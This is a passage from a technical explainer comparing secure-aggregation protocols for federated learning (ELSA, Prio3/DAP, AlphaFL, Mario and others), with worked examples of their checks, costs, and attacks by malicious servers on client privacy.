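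For the norm check, the servers must square each entry. Instead of a full Beaver triple, they use a random number $a$ and its square, both of which they hold as shares. To square a hidden entry $x$, they reveal $e = x - a$ and use

$$x^2 = a^2 + 2ex - e^2.$$

If $x = 4$ and $a = 9$, then $e = -5$ and the formula gives 81 − 40 − 25 = 16. The servers apply the formula to their shares, add up the squares of all the entries, and subtract the square of the bound. They then run another computation on the shares that reveals whether the result is negative but not its size. With a bound of 10, client 1 gets 16 − 100 = −84 and passes. If client 3 sends a 15, the most that four bits allow, it gets 225 − 100 = 125 and fails.

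### Random numbers from clients who may cheat

These calculations use up a random number and its square for every entry, and correlated random numbers for the oblivious transfers on every bit. The servers can produce these numbers together, but that takes a lot of communication. ELSA's main innovation is to have each client supply the numbers for its own update. This doesn't threaten the client's privacy, since the client already knows the update, and producing the numbers takes little more than picking them at random.

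But a malicious client could supply false material. Client 3 could send a 15 with $a = 9$ and claim that the square of 9 is −119, which is 200 too low. The servers would then calculate the square of 15 as 25 instead of 225 and accept the update.

To prevent this, each client must send two pairs for every entry, and the servers use up one to test the other. Call the pairs $(a, c)$ and $(a', c')$, where $c$ and $c'$ are supposed to be the squares. The servers pick a random odd number $t$, reveal $d = ta - a'$, and check that

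$$t^2c - c' - 2tda + d^2 = 0.$$

With the honest pairs (9, 81) and (4, 16) and $t = 3$, $d$ is 23 and the left side is 729 − 16 − 1,242 + 529 = 0. If the client claims −119 instead of 81, the left side becomes −1,800, which is −200 times $t^2$. The client could cancel this with a matching error in the second pair only if it knew $t$ before sending the pairs. With Rathee and colleagues' settings, a false pair passes with probability at most $2^{-61}$. A similar test covers the material for the oblivious transfers.

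### Catching a server that tampers

A malicious server could still read clients' data in the protocol described so far. Suppose server A adds a large error to the second message it offers in an oblivious transfer. Server B takes that message only if its own bit is 1, so the error reaches the final total only in that case. Server A can therefore learn server B's bit from the total and combine it with its own bit to learn the client's.

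The client can help to catch this because it knows both sets of shares and all the random material, so it can work out every message the two servers should exchange while processing its update. It sends both servers a digest, a short fingerprint of those messages. If server A tampers with a message, the digest won't match what server B received, and server B drops the client's update before it is added to the total.

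The servers compare digests before they reveal whether an update passed its checks, because a pass or fail based on tampered messages could leak private information. The client needs $t$ to calculate the digest, but it must not know $t$ when it chooses its random material. ELSA therefore derives $t$ from a hash of what the client submits, so the client can calculate $t$ but has no practical way to steer it towards a useful value.

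The digest doesn't cover the last step, in which each server adds up its shares of the accepted updates and the two exchange their totals. Suppose the accepted updates are 4 and 5, server A's shares add up to 30, and server B's add up to −21. If server A announces 1,030 instead of 30, the published total is 1,009 instead of 9. The total is off by 1,000 whatever the clients sent, so server A learns nothing about their updates from the error. It could have calculated 1,009 itself from the true total. In the oblivious transfer attack, by contrast, the error appeared only if a secret bit was 1.

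This error doesn't harm privacy, but it can harm the model. ELSA's formal definition of privacy allows a malicious server to learn the honest total and then choose any output, so the server can corrupt the model without poisoned updates from clients. It can also let such updates through. The servers reveal the result of each norm check by exchanging shares of a single bit, which the digest doesn't cover, so a malicious server can turn a fail into a pass by flipping its share.

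The two guarantees are also harder to separate over several rounds. A server that chooses the output of one round also chooses the model that clients train in the next, and it could design that model to make updates leak more. ELSA would still reveal only the total, but the total might reveal more about a particular client.

### Why the total needs a minimum number of contributors

A malicious server can get an honest client's update dropped by tampering with messages about it, because the other server excludes a client when it finds a mismatch. If the malicious server did this to every client but one, the total would equal the remaining client's update. The honest server therefore does not reveal a total that includes fewer than a set minimum of clients.

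The minimum has to allow for malicious clients, since the attacker knows their updates and can subtract them. Suppose 100 clients take part and at most 10 are malicious. With a minimum of 60, any total the servers reveal combines at least 50 honest updates. But the malicious server can still exclude 40 honest clients of its choice without stopping the round. The honest server may notice that some clients' digests keep failing, but it can't tell whether any given failure is the fault of the client or the other server. The minimum also offers little protection if a server can invent clients to meet it.

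ELSA's method works only for checks that examine one client at a time, because a client can predict the servers' messages about its own update but not about the distance between its update and someone else's. Designers who use this method to get privacy against a malicious server therefore give up Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, which schemes with two passive servers can run. Rathee and colleagues don't think this is a great loss. They cite earlier work in which norm checks did as well as more complex rules against attackers who try to make a production model fail in general.

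### What the stronger privacy costs

Rathee and colleagues compared ELSA with a version that protects privacy only against a passive server. Protection against a malicious server increased the running time by 7–25% and the traffic by a negligible amount. They tested models with 200,000 parameters with 50 and 200 clients, and models with 800,000 parameters with 50 clients. The servers were two rented Amazon machines, one in Ohio and one in Virginia, each with 32 virtual processors and a 10-gigabit connection. A third machine, with 64 virtual processors, simulated all the clients. The timings exclude training.

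The increase is small partly because the passive version of ELSA already requires clients to upload a lot of data. A client that supplies all of the random material uploads about 137 times as much as one that sends only its update. For 500,000 parameters, each client uploaded 258 megabytes, even without the material for the norm check. At the same rate, the 45-megabyte update for ResNet-18 would require an upload of about 6 gigabytes per round, more than BREA would need with 100 clients. Rounding each entry to 8 bits instead of 32 would reduce this to just under 2 gigabytes. Either upload is impractical for most phones, though hospitals or banks could manage it.

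Clients with slow connections can leave some of this work to the servers. If a client supplies only the pairs for squaring, its upload shrinks by a factor of 16. When 10% of clients do this, the total running time rises by 5% and traffic between the servers by 15%. If 10% of clients supply no random material at all, the running time and traffic both roughly double. If half of clients supply none, the running time triples and the traffic grows sixfold. Rathee and colleagues measured these effects on the passive version.

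ELSA is much faster than RoFL, whose single server relies on zero-knowledge proofs for the norm check. With 48 clients and a model of 62,000 parameters, ELSA took 1.9 seconds and RoFL took 278. With 818,000 parameters, the times were 18.1 and 4,742 seconds. Rathee and colleagues couldn't get RoFL's code to run, so they used its published times from similar hardware, but the gap is large enough that this hardly matters. The more important difference is that only ELSA needs a second operator who won't collude with the first.

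### The same split in internet standards

Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh introduced in 2017, offers a similar split guarantee for collecting statistics. Clients send shares of their data to two or more servers, with a proof that the data are valid. Prio's servers exchange almost no data, but they do much more computation than ELSA's. In a test by Rathee and colleagues with 200 clients and 500,000 parameters, where the only check was a limit on the size of each entry, Prio's servers took 458 seconds and ELSA's took 31. Each of ELSA's servers sent 12.8 gigabytes, compared with about 10 kilobytes for Prio's.

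Systems that divide trust between operators have been in use for years. Rathee and colleagues list Mozilla's use of Prio for Firefox telemetry and the analytics for COVID-19 exposure notifications. These systems collect statistics and don't train models, but they must also add up private numbers from clients who may lie.

Barnes and colleagues specify a newer version called Prio3, in which clients prove that their inputs are valid. In the simplest case, a client is supposed to send a single bit, 0 or 1. Once it has split the number into shares, neither server can tell whether it sent 1 or 100. The client therefore has to prove, without revealing its number $b$, that $b(b-1) = 0$, which is true exactly when $b$ is 0 or 1.

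The client picks a random number $s$ and takes the line $f$ that has the value $s$ at 0 and $b$ at 1. It then multiplies out $p(x) = f(x)(f(x) - 1)$ and sends the servers shares of $b$, $s$ and the coefficients of $p$. For example, if $b = 1$ and $s = 3$, the line is $f(x) = 3 - 2x$ and the product is $p(x) = 6 - 10x + 4x^2$.

The servers check that $p(1) = 0$ and that $p(r) = f(r)(f(r) - 1)$ at a random point $r$ that the client couldn't predict. Each server can evaluate its own shares of $f$ and $p$ at a known point, so the two only need to exchange and add the results. At $r = 5$, $f$ is −7 and $p$ is 56, which equals −7 times −8, so the servers accept. They can't work out $b$ from −7, because they don't know $s$.

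Suppose the client sends $b = 2$, again with $s = 3$. The line becomes $f(x) = 3 - x$, and the true product is 2 at $x = 1$, so the client must send a false $p$ to pass the first check. If it sends the same $p$ as before, the servers find that $p(5)$ is 56 while $f(5)(f(5) - 1)$ is 6, and they reject it. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a false proof almost never passes if the servers pick $r$ from a very large set. For larger numbers, Prio3 has the client break the number into bits and prove that each bit is 0 or 1.

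The servers derive random points like $r$ from a secret verification key. Barnes and colleagues require them to hide this key from clients, who could otherwise forge proofs. The servers must also fix the key before they process any data, because a malicious server might otherwise choose a key that reveals a client's value. In the example, setting $r$ to 1 would reveal $b$ directly. A separate security analysis, also called *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions*, includes a proof that Prio3 achieves its goals for privacy and resistance to invalid data.

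None of this prevents a server from changing the result. In their June 2026 draft, Barnes and colleagues warn that a server can do so undetected by altering its share of the total, as in ELSA. Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues (2026) give the same warning in *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*, which sets out how to run schemes such as Prio3 over the web. They add that a server can also leave out reports (the messages in which clients submit their data) or interfere with the check on an individual report. Their protocol, DAP, keeps individual data private if at least one of its two servers is honest, but guarantees a correct result only if both are.

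Prio3 would also be a weak defence against poisoning in federated learning. The draft defines five variants, and the closest fit limits the size of each entry in a list of numbers. None of the five checks the Euclidean norm of the whole list. If a model has a million parameters and each entry of an update can be as large as 1, an attacker can send an update with a norm of 1,000. The servers also can't tell from the proofs whether a client is telling the truth. Geoghegan and colleagues give the example of a survey of people's heights that accepts values from 80 to 250 centimetres. The servers would reject a report of 400 but accept any number of false reports of 250.

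DAP's minimum batch size serves the same purpose as ELSA's minimum number of contributors, but it counts reports, and one client can send several. In one of DAP's modes, the lead server chooses which reports to combine, so a malicious lead server could fill a batch with one client's reports. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest authenticating clients so that both servers can check how many different clients contributed to a batch. Where this isn't practical, they suggest hiding which client sent which report or adding noise for differential privacy.

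They also warn that two independent operators may depend on the same supplier. If both store unencrypted shares with one cloud company, that company can recombine them. ELSA's two test servers both ran on Amazon's cloud, which is fine for measuring speed but would be questionable in a real deployment.

By November 2026, neither specification had been published as an RFC, the numbered series for internet standards and related documents. Barnes and colleagues released another revision in August, which now has the consensus of the responsible research group and keeps the warning about servers altering the result. The latest version of DAP dates from October. Its working group has reached consensus on it, but it still needs revision and is waiting for another document it refers to. The group originally planned to submit it for publication in December 2023.

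Thomson (2026), at Mozilla, has drafted extensions that would let DAP support the Attribution API, a proposed browser feature for measuring how well adverts work. The incentive argument may be weaker in advertising than in public health, because a company that sells adverts can profit from inflated results.

### Labels that hide the split

Rathee and colleagues carefully distinguish "malicious privacy", which ELSA provides, from "malicious security", which means privacy and correctness together. But their comparison table has separate columns for malicious privacy and resilience to poisoning, and ELSA gets a tick in both. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that ELSA resists poisoning even when a server is malicious. RoFL and EIFFeL, both single-server schemes that check clients' updates, get the same two ticks. The table doesn't show whether their checks would still work if the server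 cheated.

"Verifiable" is just as easy to misread. In the specifications, it means that the servers can check that clients' data are valid. The specifications used to call this property "robustness", which is no clearer about who might be cheating. Elsewhere in federated learning, verifiable aggregation usually means that clients can check the server's result, which Prio3 doesn't allow.

"Untrusted" is also ambiguous. Rathee and colleagues call clients untrusted sources of random numbers in the strict sense that a client may send anything, so the servers test what it sends. Designers who call a server untrusted may mean only that it might read the data, while still relying on it to run the poisoning checks.

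## The view that security against malicious servers is now affordable

ELSA's output is guaranteed to be correct only if its servers are passive. Several newer designs remove this requirement, some with modest reported overhead. If full protection adds only a few seconds to each round, assuming a passive server saves too little time to justify the risk, and nobody needs to argue about an operator's incentives or the skill of its auditors.

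Whether this view is right depends on what the low-overhead designs protect against. In several cases, the low overhead figure is for a version of the design with a weaker guarantee or no poisoning check.

### Tags that a server can't forge

*AlphaFL* (Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues, 2025) keeps ELSA's two servers and norm check but attaches a tag to every shared value. The tag is the value multiplied by a secret key. The servers hold additive shares of the value, the key and the tag, so neither server knows the key. The method comes from SPDZ2k, a general protocol for computing on shared data when some participants may cheat.

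In the earlier example, the accepted updates were 4 and 5, server A's shares added up to 30, and server B's added up to −21. Suppose the key is 7, of which A holds 3 and B holds 4. The tag for the total, 9, should then be 7 × 9 = 63, which the servers might hold as 100 and −37. Each server gets its share of this tag by adding its shares of the tags for 4 and 5.

To check an announced total, each server multiplies it by its part of the key and subtracts the result from its share of the tag. The two answers should cancel:

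| | Server A | Server B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the key | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Share of the tag | 100 | −37 | 63 |
| Check on the true total, 9 | 73 | −73 | 0 |
| Check on a false total, 1,009 | −2,927 | −4,073 | −7,000 |

In ELSA, server A can add 1,000 to the total without anyone noticing. To do the same in AlphaFL, it would also have to add 7,000 to its answer, a number it can't work out without B's part of the key. Both servers commit to their answers before revealing them, so A can't wait to see B's and match it. In the tests, each part of the key was a random 63-bit number, which makes a lucky guess extremely unlikely.

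### From commitment to a verified total

The servers can't create the first tags from the shares a client sends, because a malicious server could change its share beforehand and get a valid tag for the wrong value. In the more efficient of AlphaFL's two versions, the servers therefore give both parts of the key to every client. The client writes its update in binary, computes the tags itself and sends each server its shares.

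A client that knows the key could still send false tags. To catch this, the servers pick a random multiplier for each value and test whether the weighted sum of the tags matches the weighted sum of the values. The client can't predict the multipliers, so a false tag passes with probability at most $2^{-63}$. The client also includes one extra random value, which stops the weighted sum from revealing anything about the update.

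The norm check then works much as it does in ELSA, with tags on every intermediate result. The main difference is that the servers calculate the bound from the clients' own updates and keep it hidden. Jiang and colleagues set the bound to the average length of the updates. If the lengths are 4, 5 and 100, and the entries have enough bits to hold the 100, the average is 36.3 and the check rejects only the update of length 100.

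The average is a poor bound because it rejects every update of above-average length, even when all clients are honest. Attackers can also raise it. If a fourth client sends 30, the average of all four lengths is 34.75 and the 30 passes, although it would have failed without the 100. The median would be harder to manipulate, and earlier work recommends it, but Jiang and colleagues leave the choice to later research. Their printed protocol also averages the squared lengths and then squares the average, which would raise the bound to 3,347 and let the 100 through. That is probably a slip, but they didn't test the filter against poisoning.

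ELSA's servers learn which clients pass. If AlphaFL revealed this, an attacker could find the hidden bound by submitting updates of different lengths. The servers instead keep each result as a hidden bit $y$, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and multiply every entry $x$ of the update by it. They prepare a random number $a$, a random bit $b$ and the product $c = ab$, all of them hidden. They then reveal $e = x - a$ and whether $y$ and $b$ are equal, and use

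$$xy = \begin{cases} c + eb & \text{if } y = b \\ x - (c + eb) & \text{if } y \ne b. \end{cases}$$

Client 1's update of 4 passes. If $a = 9$ and $b = 1$, then $c = 9$ and $e = -5$, and the result is 9 − 5 = 4. Client 3's update of 100 fails. If $a = 30$ and $b = 1$, then $c = 30$ and $e = 70$, and the result is 100 − (30 + 70) = 0. The servers do all of this on shares, so neither learns whose update became zero. The method takes one exchange of messages instead of the usual two and sends about half as much data.

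The servers also add up the hidden bits and reveal only the number of accepted updates. If too few were accepted, they stop. Otherwise they check the tags on everything they have revealed so far, and only then open the total and check its tag. If they opened the total first, a total that a server had tampered with could expose a client's data before anyone noticed.

### What AlphaFL costs, and what one colluding client changes

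Jiang and colleagues ran AlphaFL and ELSA on the same workstation, with 10 to 40 clients and models of 100,000 and 300,000 parameters. The lower-overhead version of AlphaFL took 25–79% longer than ELSA and sent slightly less data. With 40 clients and the larger model, a round took 21.4 seconds with AlphaFL and 12.2 seconds with ELSA. Over 500 rounds, AlphaFL would take about 76 minutes longer, which most operators could accept.

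But the overhead grows with the number of clients, from 25–34% with 10 clients to 75–79% with 40. Each extra client adds about twice as much time to AlphaFL as to ELSA, so with hundreds of clients the overhead should approach 100%.

The timings also exclude preparation. AlphaFL's servers need a tagged random bit for every bit of every update, which comes to 384 million when 40 clients each send 300,000 32-bit parameters. Preparation can take longer than the round, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' test of Multi-Krum. ELSA avoids much of this work by getting the random material from clients, so comparing the two systems without preparation time probably favours AlphaFL.

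Collusion between a server and a client is a bigger problem. In the lower-overhead version of AlphaFL, every client knows the whole key, and a malicious server that gets it from just one client can forge any tag. The server could then change the total undetected, or falsify the hidden bits so that the total includes only one honest client's update and reveals it. ELSA keeps updates private even then. This version of AlphaFL is therefore stronger than ELSA against a server that acts alone, but weaker against one that colludes with a client. Such collusion is easy to arrange, because whoever controls a server may be able to enrol a client of their own. A poisoning defence already assumes that some clients are malicious, so it is odd to assume that none of them would help a malicious server.

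AlphaFL's second version resists collusion by keeping the key secret from the clients. To make a tag, a client and a server must therefore multiply the client's update by the server's part of the key without revealing their inputs to each other. They use vector oblivious linear evaluation, a protocol that gives each of them a random-looking share of every product. This step takes about 90% of the running time. A round took between 28.7 and 338.2 seconds, 19 to 28 times as long as with ELSA, and sent about 39 times as much data. With 40 clients and 300,000 parameters, each round sent 387 gigabytes, or nearly 10 gigabytes per client. That much traffic might be workable for a few hospitals with fast connections, but not for phones.

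Jiang and colleagues found a similar weakness in MP-SPDZ, the software library they built AlphaFL on. The library's own method for taking in clients' data is secure if servers and clients don't collude, but a server colluding with a client can use it to learn the honest server's part of the key.

### More servers and a majority vote

*Mario*, by Nguyen, Lepoint and Trieu, encrypts each update instead of secret-sharing it, and allows any number of servers. The servers jointly create a public key and hold the matching secret key as Shamir shares. Clients encrypt their updates with the public key. Any server can add up the encrypted updates, but decrypting anything requires $t$ of the $n$ servers.

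Each client sends its encrypted update to a lead server and a hash of it to the others. The lead server forwards the update, and the others check it against the hash to detect any changes. Every server then adds up the valid updates independently. Honest servers help to decrypt only a genuine sum, so a malicious server can't trick them into decrypting a single client's update. Each server that helps must prove that it did its part correctly. The clients accept the result that most servers report.

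Nguyen and colleagues offer privacy even if all but one of the servers are malicious, and correct results if fewer than half are. However, these guarantees need different settings of $t$, the number of servers needed to decrypt. With ten servers and $t = 6$, five malicious servers can't decrypt anything, and the result is still correct if up to four are malicious. Raising $t$ to 10 would protect privacy against nine malicious servers, but any one server could then block decryption.

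Clients must also prove that each entry of their update lies within a set range. Mario uses the proof from ACORN, a single-server system. To show that $x$ is a whole number between 0 and 10, the client proves that it knows three whole numbers whose squares, together with $(2x - 10)^2$, add up to 101. For $x = 4$, it can use 9, 4 and 0, because 4 + 81 + 16 + 0 = 101. For $x = 100$, no numbers work, because $(2x - 10)^2$ is already 36,100. Suitable numbers exist for every $x$ in the range, because $101 - (2x - 10)^2$ is then positive and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and every such number is a sum of three squares. The proof reveals neither $x$ nor the three numbers. A second proof shows that the client encrypted the same $x$.

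The reported 3.4-fold speed-up over ELSA doesn't include the time these proofs take. With 1,000 clients and 44,426 parameters, Mario took 11.4 seconds and ELSA took 38.7, but that version of Mario doesn't check the clients' updates. With the proofs, Mario would take an estimated 123.1 seconds, 3.2 times as long as ELSA. Even then, Mario limits only the size of each entry in an update, while ELSA also limits the length of the whole update. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the time for the proofs from ACORN's published figures and left out the time the servers need to make sure they have all received the same messages.

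Clients do most of the extra work. By the same estimates, a client needs 22 seconds to prove that an update with 16,384 parameters is valid, and about 25 minutes for one with a million. At that rate, the proof for a ResNet-18 update would take more than four hours per round.

Nguyen and colleagues also thank the designers of SCIF, another system for malicious servers, for finding a security flaw in Mario's original protocol. Protocols like these can fail in more ways than passive ones, and measuring running times doesn't expose such failures.

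### One server and many proofs

Karakoç, Küpçü and Önen argue in *Fault Tolerant and Malicious Secure Federated Learning* that assuming two or more non-colluding servers is often unrealistic. Zero-knowledge proofs let a single server check updates that it can't see.

RoFL is the best-known example. Its clients use Bulletproofs, which repeatedly fold a long list of numbers into one half as long. This keeps the proofs short, but clients have to do slow cryptographic operations on every entry. Jiang and colleagues compared RoFL with both versions of AlphaFL, using only four clients because RoFL crashed with more:

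| Parameters | RoFL | AlphaFL (cheaper) | AlphaFL (collusion-resistant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62,000 | 1,848 s, 68 MB | 0.6 s, 200 MB | 7.8 s, 8.2 GB |
| 273,000 | 14,107 s, 301 MB | 2.9 s, 887 MB | 32.8 s, 36.3 GB |
| 818,000 | 28,345 s, 898 MB | 6.3 s, 2.6 GB | 95.8 s, 108.2 GB |

Rathee and colleagues used published times for RoFL that are much shorter, so the exact ratios depend heavily on the set-up. But RoFL is slow by either measure, and its main advantages are that it needs only one server and generates little traffic.

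EIFFeL has clients use Shamir's scheme to split their updates among one another, as in BREA, and check one another's proofs on the shares. This avoids the heaviest cryptography but gives clients more work, and it requires a public bulletin board that everyone can trust. ACORN adds range proofs to ordinary secure aggregation. To remove cheating clients instead of just detecting them, it also needs clients to help prove that the masks are correct.

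Proofs about clients' updates don't show that the server added them up correctly. Karakoç and colleagues class RoFL as secure only with a passive server, and say that EIFFeL and ACORN protect only input privacy against a malicious one. That would put EIFFeL and ACORN on a par with ELSA. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), however, in *MUDGUARD*, consider EIFFeL's "malicious" server equivalent to a passive one, because it only tries to infer private data. Kasyap and colleagues mark ACORN, but not EIFFeL, as covering malicious servers.

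Karakoç and colleagues designed three protocols, of which only FULLSA3 treats the server as fully malicious. To stop the server from changing the total, they use tags from an earlier scheme, PUDA. These work much like AlphaFL's, except that only the clients hold the secret. In PUDA, all clients hold the same secret, so the server could again forge a total by colluding with one client. PUDA also needs a trusted dealer to hand out the keys.

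In FULLSA, assuming an honest-but-curious server does reduce the overhead of range checks. FULLSA1 and FULLSA2 check ranges with oblivious transfer, which is safe only if the server follows the protocol. For FULLSA3, Karakoç and colleagues had to replace oblivious transfer with zero-knowledge range proofs, following RoFL's approach.

### Rules that compare clients

Most of these systems check only the range of each entry or the length of the update. MUDGUARD's servers compare the clients' hidden updates by direction and size and sort them into clusters. The system is meant to work even if most clients are malicious. It uses at least three servers and assumes that fewer than half of the servers are malicious.

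If most clients may be malicious, the largest cluster isn't necessarily the honest one. MUDGUARD therefore averages each cluster separately and returns each average only to the clients in that cluster. Clients can check that the servers calculated the average correctly. In Wang and colleagues' tests, accuracy under attack was on average about 0.8 percentage points lower than in ordinary federated learning without attackers, and backdoors succeeded at most 5% of the time. A round with ResNet-18 took 48 seconds and 5.9 gigabytes, compared with 24 seconds and 0.76 gigabytes for ordinary federated learning.

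Separate averages can threaten privacy, though. If the servers put an honest client's 5 in the same cluster as an attacker's 100, the attacker can subtract 100 from the total and recover the 5. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Separate averages also don't help a company that wants a single model, because it still has to decide which cluster's average to use.

PRoVeFL, the 2026 scheme by Kasyap and colleagues, runs Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust with two or more servers, only one of which must be honest. Clients encrypt their updates with a joint key, so all the servers must take part in decryption. Clients also multiply each update by a secret random number $r$. The servers calculate distances on the encrypted updates and decrypt the results. If $r = 3$, the squared distances 1, 9,025 and 9,216 become 9, 81,225 and 82,944. The order stays the same, so the servers can run Krum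 on these numbers without further encryption. The servers check each other's results and refuse to decrypt any that are wrong.

Kasyap and colleagues report times of 0.73 seconds per client and 3.5 seconds per server with 200 clients and 500,000 parameters, compared with 38.0 and 31.4 seconds for ELSA. But this comparison used only a relaxed limit on the size of each entry, and they report no running time for checking the servers, only a count of operations. To verify Krum, a server has to check every pair of clients on every entry that the other server processed. With 100 clients, 100,000 parameters and two servers, that comes to about 250 million checks. Each requires a pairing, a cryptographic operation that typically takes around a millisecond, so the checks would take one processor core almost three days.

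PRoVeFL's published design also has a serious privacy problem. Every client publishes $g^u$ for each entry $u$ of its update, where $g$ is public, so that the servers can check each other. Anyone can recover $u$ from $g^u$ because the entries are small, although this would be practically impossible if $u$ were a huge random number. If an entry lies between 0 and 15, for example, anyone can calculate $g^0$ to $g^{15}$ and see which one matches. Even for a 32-bit entry, a standard shortcut takes only about 130,000 multiplications. Pedersen commitments prevent this by mixing in a second, random number. Without something similar, PRoVeFL would reveal the updates it is supposed to hide, so its running times are weak evidence that full protection requires little computation.

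### A server that stops

A two-server system can't finish a round if either server refuses to continue. Jiang and colleagues say that AlphaFL can't prevent a malicious server from disconnecting, or from falsely claiming that a check failed. Although tags can prevent the servers from publishing a wrong total, a round may still end without any total being published.

Mario can guarantee delivery because the honest servers can finish without the others, which also changes the effect of adding servers. Suppose again that each server independently has a 1% chance of being under an attacker's control. With three servers and $t = 2$, an attacker must control two of them to break either privacy or correctness in Mario, so the risk to each is about 0.03%. In ELSA, the risk is 0.01% for privacy and 2% for correctness. One faulty server can also no longer stop the training, but the operator has to find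 two independent partners instead of one.

Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous Secure Federated Learning with Byzantine aggregators*, say they know of no secure aggregation protocol that allows for servers that halt at arbitrary points. Mario is at least a partial exception. The paper's design divides clients among several servers and randomly reassigns them every round, so a server that ignores its clients can't keep excluding the same ones. The servers don't have to agree on a single model in each round, because the reassignments gradually mix everyone's updates. This lets training continue even when messages are badly delayed. But the design protects an ordinary average, and would need a separate defence against poisoned updates.

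### How much a passive server saves

ELSA's privacy protection adds 7–25% to the running time of the version that assumes two passive servers. The version of AlphaFL with lower overhead takes 25–79% longer than ELSA. Compounding the two lowest increases and the two highest gives a rough estimate that this version of AlphaFL takes about 1.3 to 2.2 times as long as the passive version of ELSA.

| Two-server design with a norm check | Protection against one malicious server | Running time |
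|---|---|---|
| ELSA, passive version | None | 1 |
| ELSA | Privacy | 1.07–1.25 |
| AlphaFL, cheaper version | Privacy and correctness, if no client colludes with the server | About 1.3–2.2 |
| AlphaFL, collusion-resistant version | Privacy and correctness | About 20–35 |

These figures are only indicative, because they combine tests run on different set-ups. Rathee and colleagues' servers were in different states, whereas Jiang and colleagues used a single workstation, a simulated delay of one millisecond and fewer clients. Longer delays would slow whichever protocol exchanges more rounds of messages. Some of AlphaFL's extra time goes to the hidden bound and hidden selection, which would be useful even with passive servers. But the omitted preparation time and the growing overhead could easily push the true figure above the range.

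Even so, other design choices affect speed much more than assuming passive servers does. RoFL, which relies on a single passive server, took about 240 to 430 times as long as the collusion-resistant version of AlphaFL, mostly because AlphaFL has a second server. The lighter version of AlphaFL was also 3 to 9 times faster than Prio+, although Prio+ relies on both its servers being passive. The choice of check matters just as much. Compressing the updates made Zhang and colleagues' Multi-Krum about 110 times faster, with passive servers in both cases.

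Assuming passive servers has done more to let designers use rules that compare clients, which ELSA can't do. But AlphaFL's tags work for any calculation on shared data, including distances between updates. With 32 clients and ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues' compressed comparison needs about 1.2 million multiplications, whereas a norm check on the full updates needs about 350 million. Running Krum on compressed, tagged updates might therefore add little computation to AlphaFL's existing check, though none of these systems implements this combination.

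## The view that a passive server assumes away the main danger

A malicious server can learn a client's update without breaking secure aggregation. It chooses the model that clients train and which clients take part, and its operator often writes the software on their devices, so it can influence which updates are summed and what they contain. Critics think the passive-server assumption leaves out the main danger, because defences that rely on it protect clients only from a server that follows the protocol.

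Gilbert (2022), in *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*, argues that the assumption of a passive server is inconsistent. Clients need secure aggregation because they don't trust the server with their data, so they have little reason to trust it to run the protocol properly. Gilbert also rejects independent third parties as a solution, since someone with enough money could bribe, hack or impersonate them.

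The usual reply is that tampering, unlike copying, leaves traces. The strength of that reply depends on who can see the traces and what they can do about them.

### Sending the target a different model

Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that a server can isolate one client's update by giving the other clients a different model. Suppose the server targets client 1, whose update is 4 in the three-client example. It sends client 1 the genuine model and the others a model that their training can't change, so their updates are zero. With the same masks as before, the clients send 4 + 7 + 20 = 31, 0 − 7 − 3 = −10 and 0 − 20 + 3 = −17. The masks cancel in the total, leaving client 1's update of 4.

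Secure aggregation works as designed here. Its security proofs assume that the server has no control over honest clients' inputs, but in federated learning clients compute those inputs from a model that the server sends. ELSA and AlphaFL have the same gap. They can guarantee that 4, 0 and 0 are added correctly, but the correct sum, 4, is what the attacker wants to know. A norm check accepts all three updates, so it doesn't help. The median would return 0 and hide the 4, so rules that compare clients may block the simplest version of the attack, provided the server can't bypass them.

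The attack works with any number of clients and takes one round per target. The target can't detect it alone, because its own model is genuine, but the other clients easily could, since honest training almost never produces an update of all zeros. If they refused to continue, the server would have too few clients left to unmask the target's update.

Pasquini and colleagues also designed a version that is much harder to notice, which lets the server learn whether the target trained on a particular example. The server adjusts the target's model so that a few parameters change only if that example is present, and adjusts the other clients' models so that those parameters never change. In the test, two parameters were enough, about 0.0007% of the model.

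The test used ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and three sets of photographs: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The server never missed an image that was present, though similar images sometimes caused false alarms. It was right about 99% of the time with batches of up to 128 images, and more than 96% of the time in the worst case. This attack reveals less than reconstructing an image would, because the server must already have the image it is looking for. But membership can itself be sensitive, for example if a hospital trains only on patients with a certain disease.

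### Surrounding the target with fake clients

A server can also fill a round with fake clients alongside one real target, then subtract the fake clients' known updates from the total to isolate the target's. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) describes this attack on a system that combines secure aggregation with distributed differential privacy. Each client adds a small share of the noise, and the shares together protect the total. With 100 clients, each adds about a tenth of the noise it would need to protect itself alone, and with 1,000 clients about a thirtieth. Fake clients add none, so only the target's own share protects its update.

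Sending clients different models doesn't achieve this, because honest clients still add noise even when their updates are zero. But Pasquini and colleagues point out that the server would still know that anything it learned from the total came from the target.

Boenisch and colleagues tested their attack mainly on CIFAR-10 images and IMDB film reviews, with 10, 100 or 1,000 clients in a round. The server also altered the model's weights so that parts of the target's update corresponded to single training examples. In one test with 50 participants, each with 20 examples, they varied the number of honest clients:

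| Honest clients, including the target | Target's examples the server could isolate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% |
| 5 | 63.3% |
| 10 | 40.0% |
| 20 | 25.0% |
| 30 | 13.3% |
| 40 | 0% |

The isolated examples were still noisy and only some of the images were recognisable, although the server could improve them by averaging several noisy copies of the same image. Many of the published images come from tests with so little noise that even an honest round would have an epsilon of about 90 (with a delta of 10⁻⁵), which is almost no protection. The study is therefore much stronger evidence against relying on secure aggregation than against adding enough noise.

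Fake clients require money and preparation, but Google researchers have already added 189 devices of their own to Gboard's training for a research project. Boenisch and colleagues assume that the server attacks in only a few rounds and trains honestly in the rest, so the model still works and nobody has much reason to investigate. They add that two or three employees can often approve a change to a company's code, so a small group could carry out the attack without the company knowing.

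They conclude that users should take part only if they trust the server or add enough noise locally to protect themselves without relying on anyone else. Local noise works against every attack in this section, but it makes the model less accurate.

### Giving every client a leaky model

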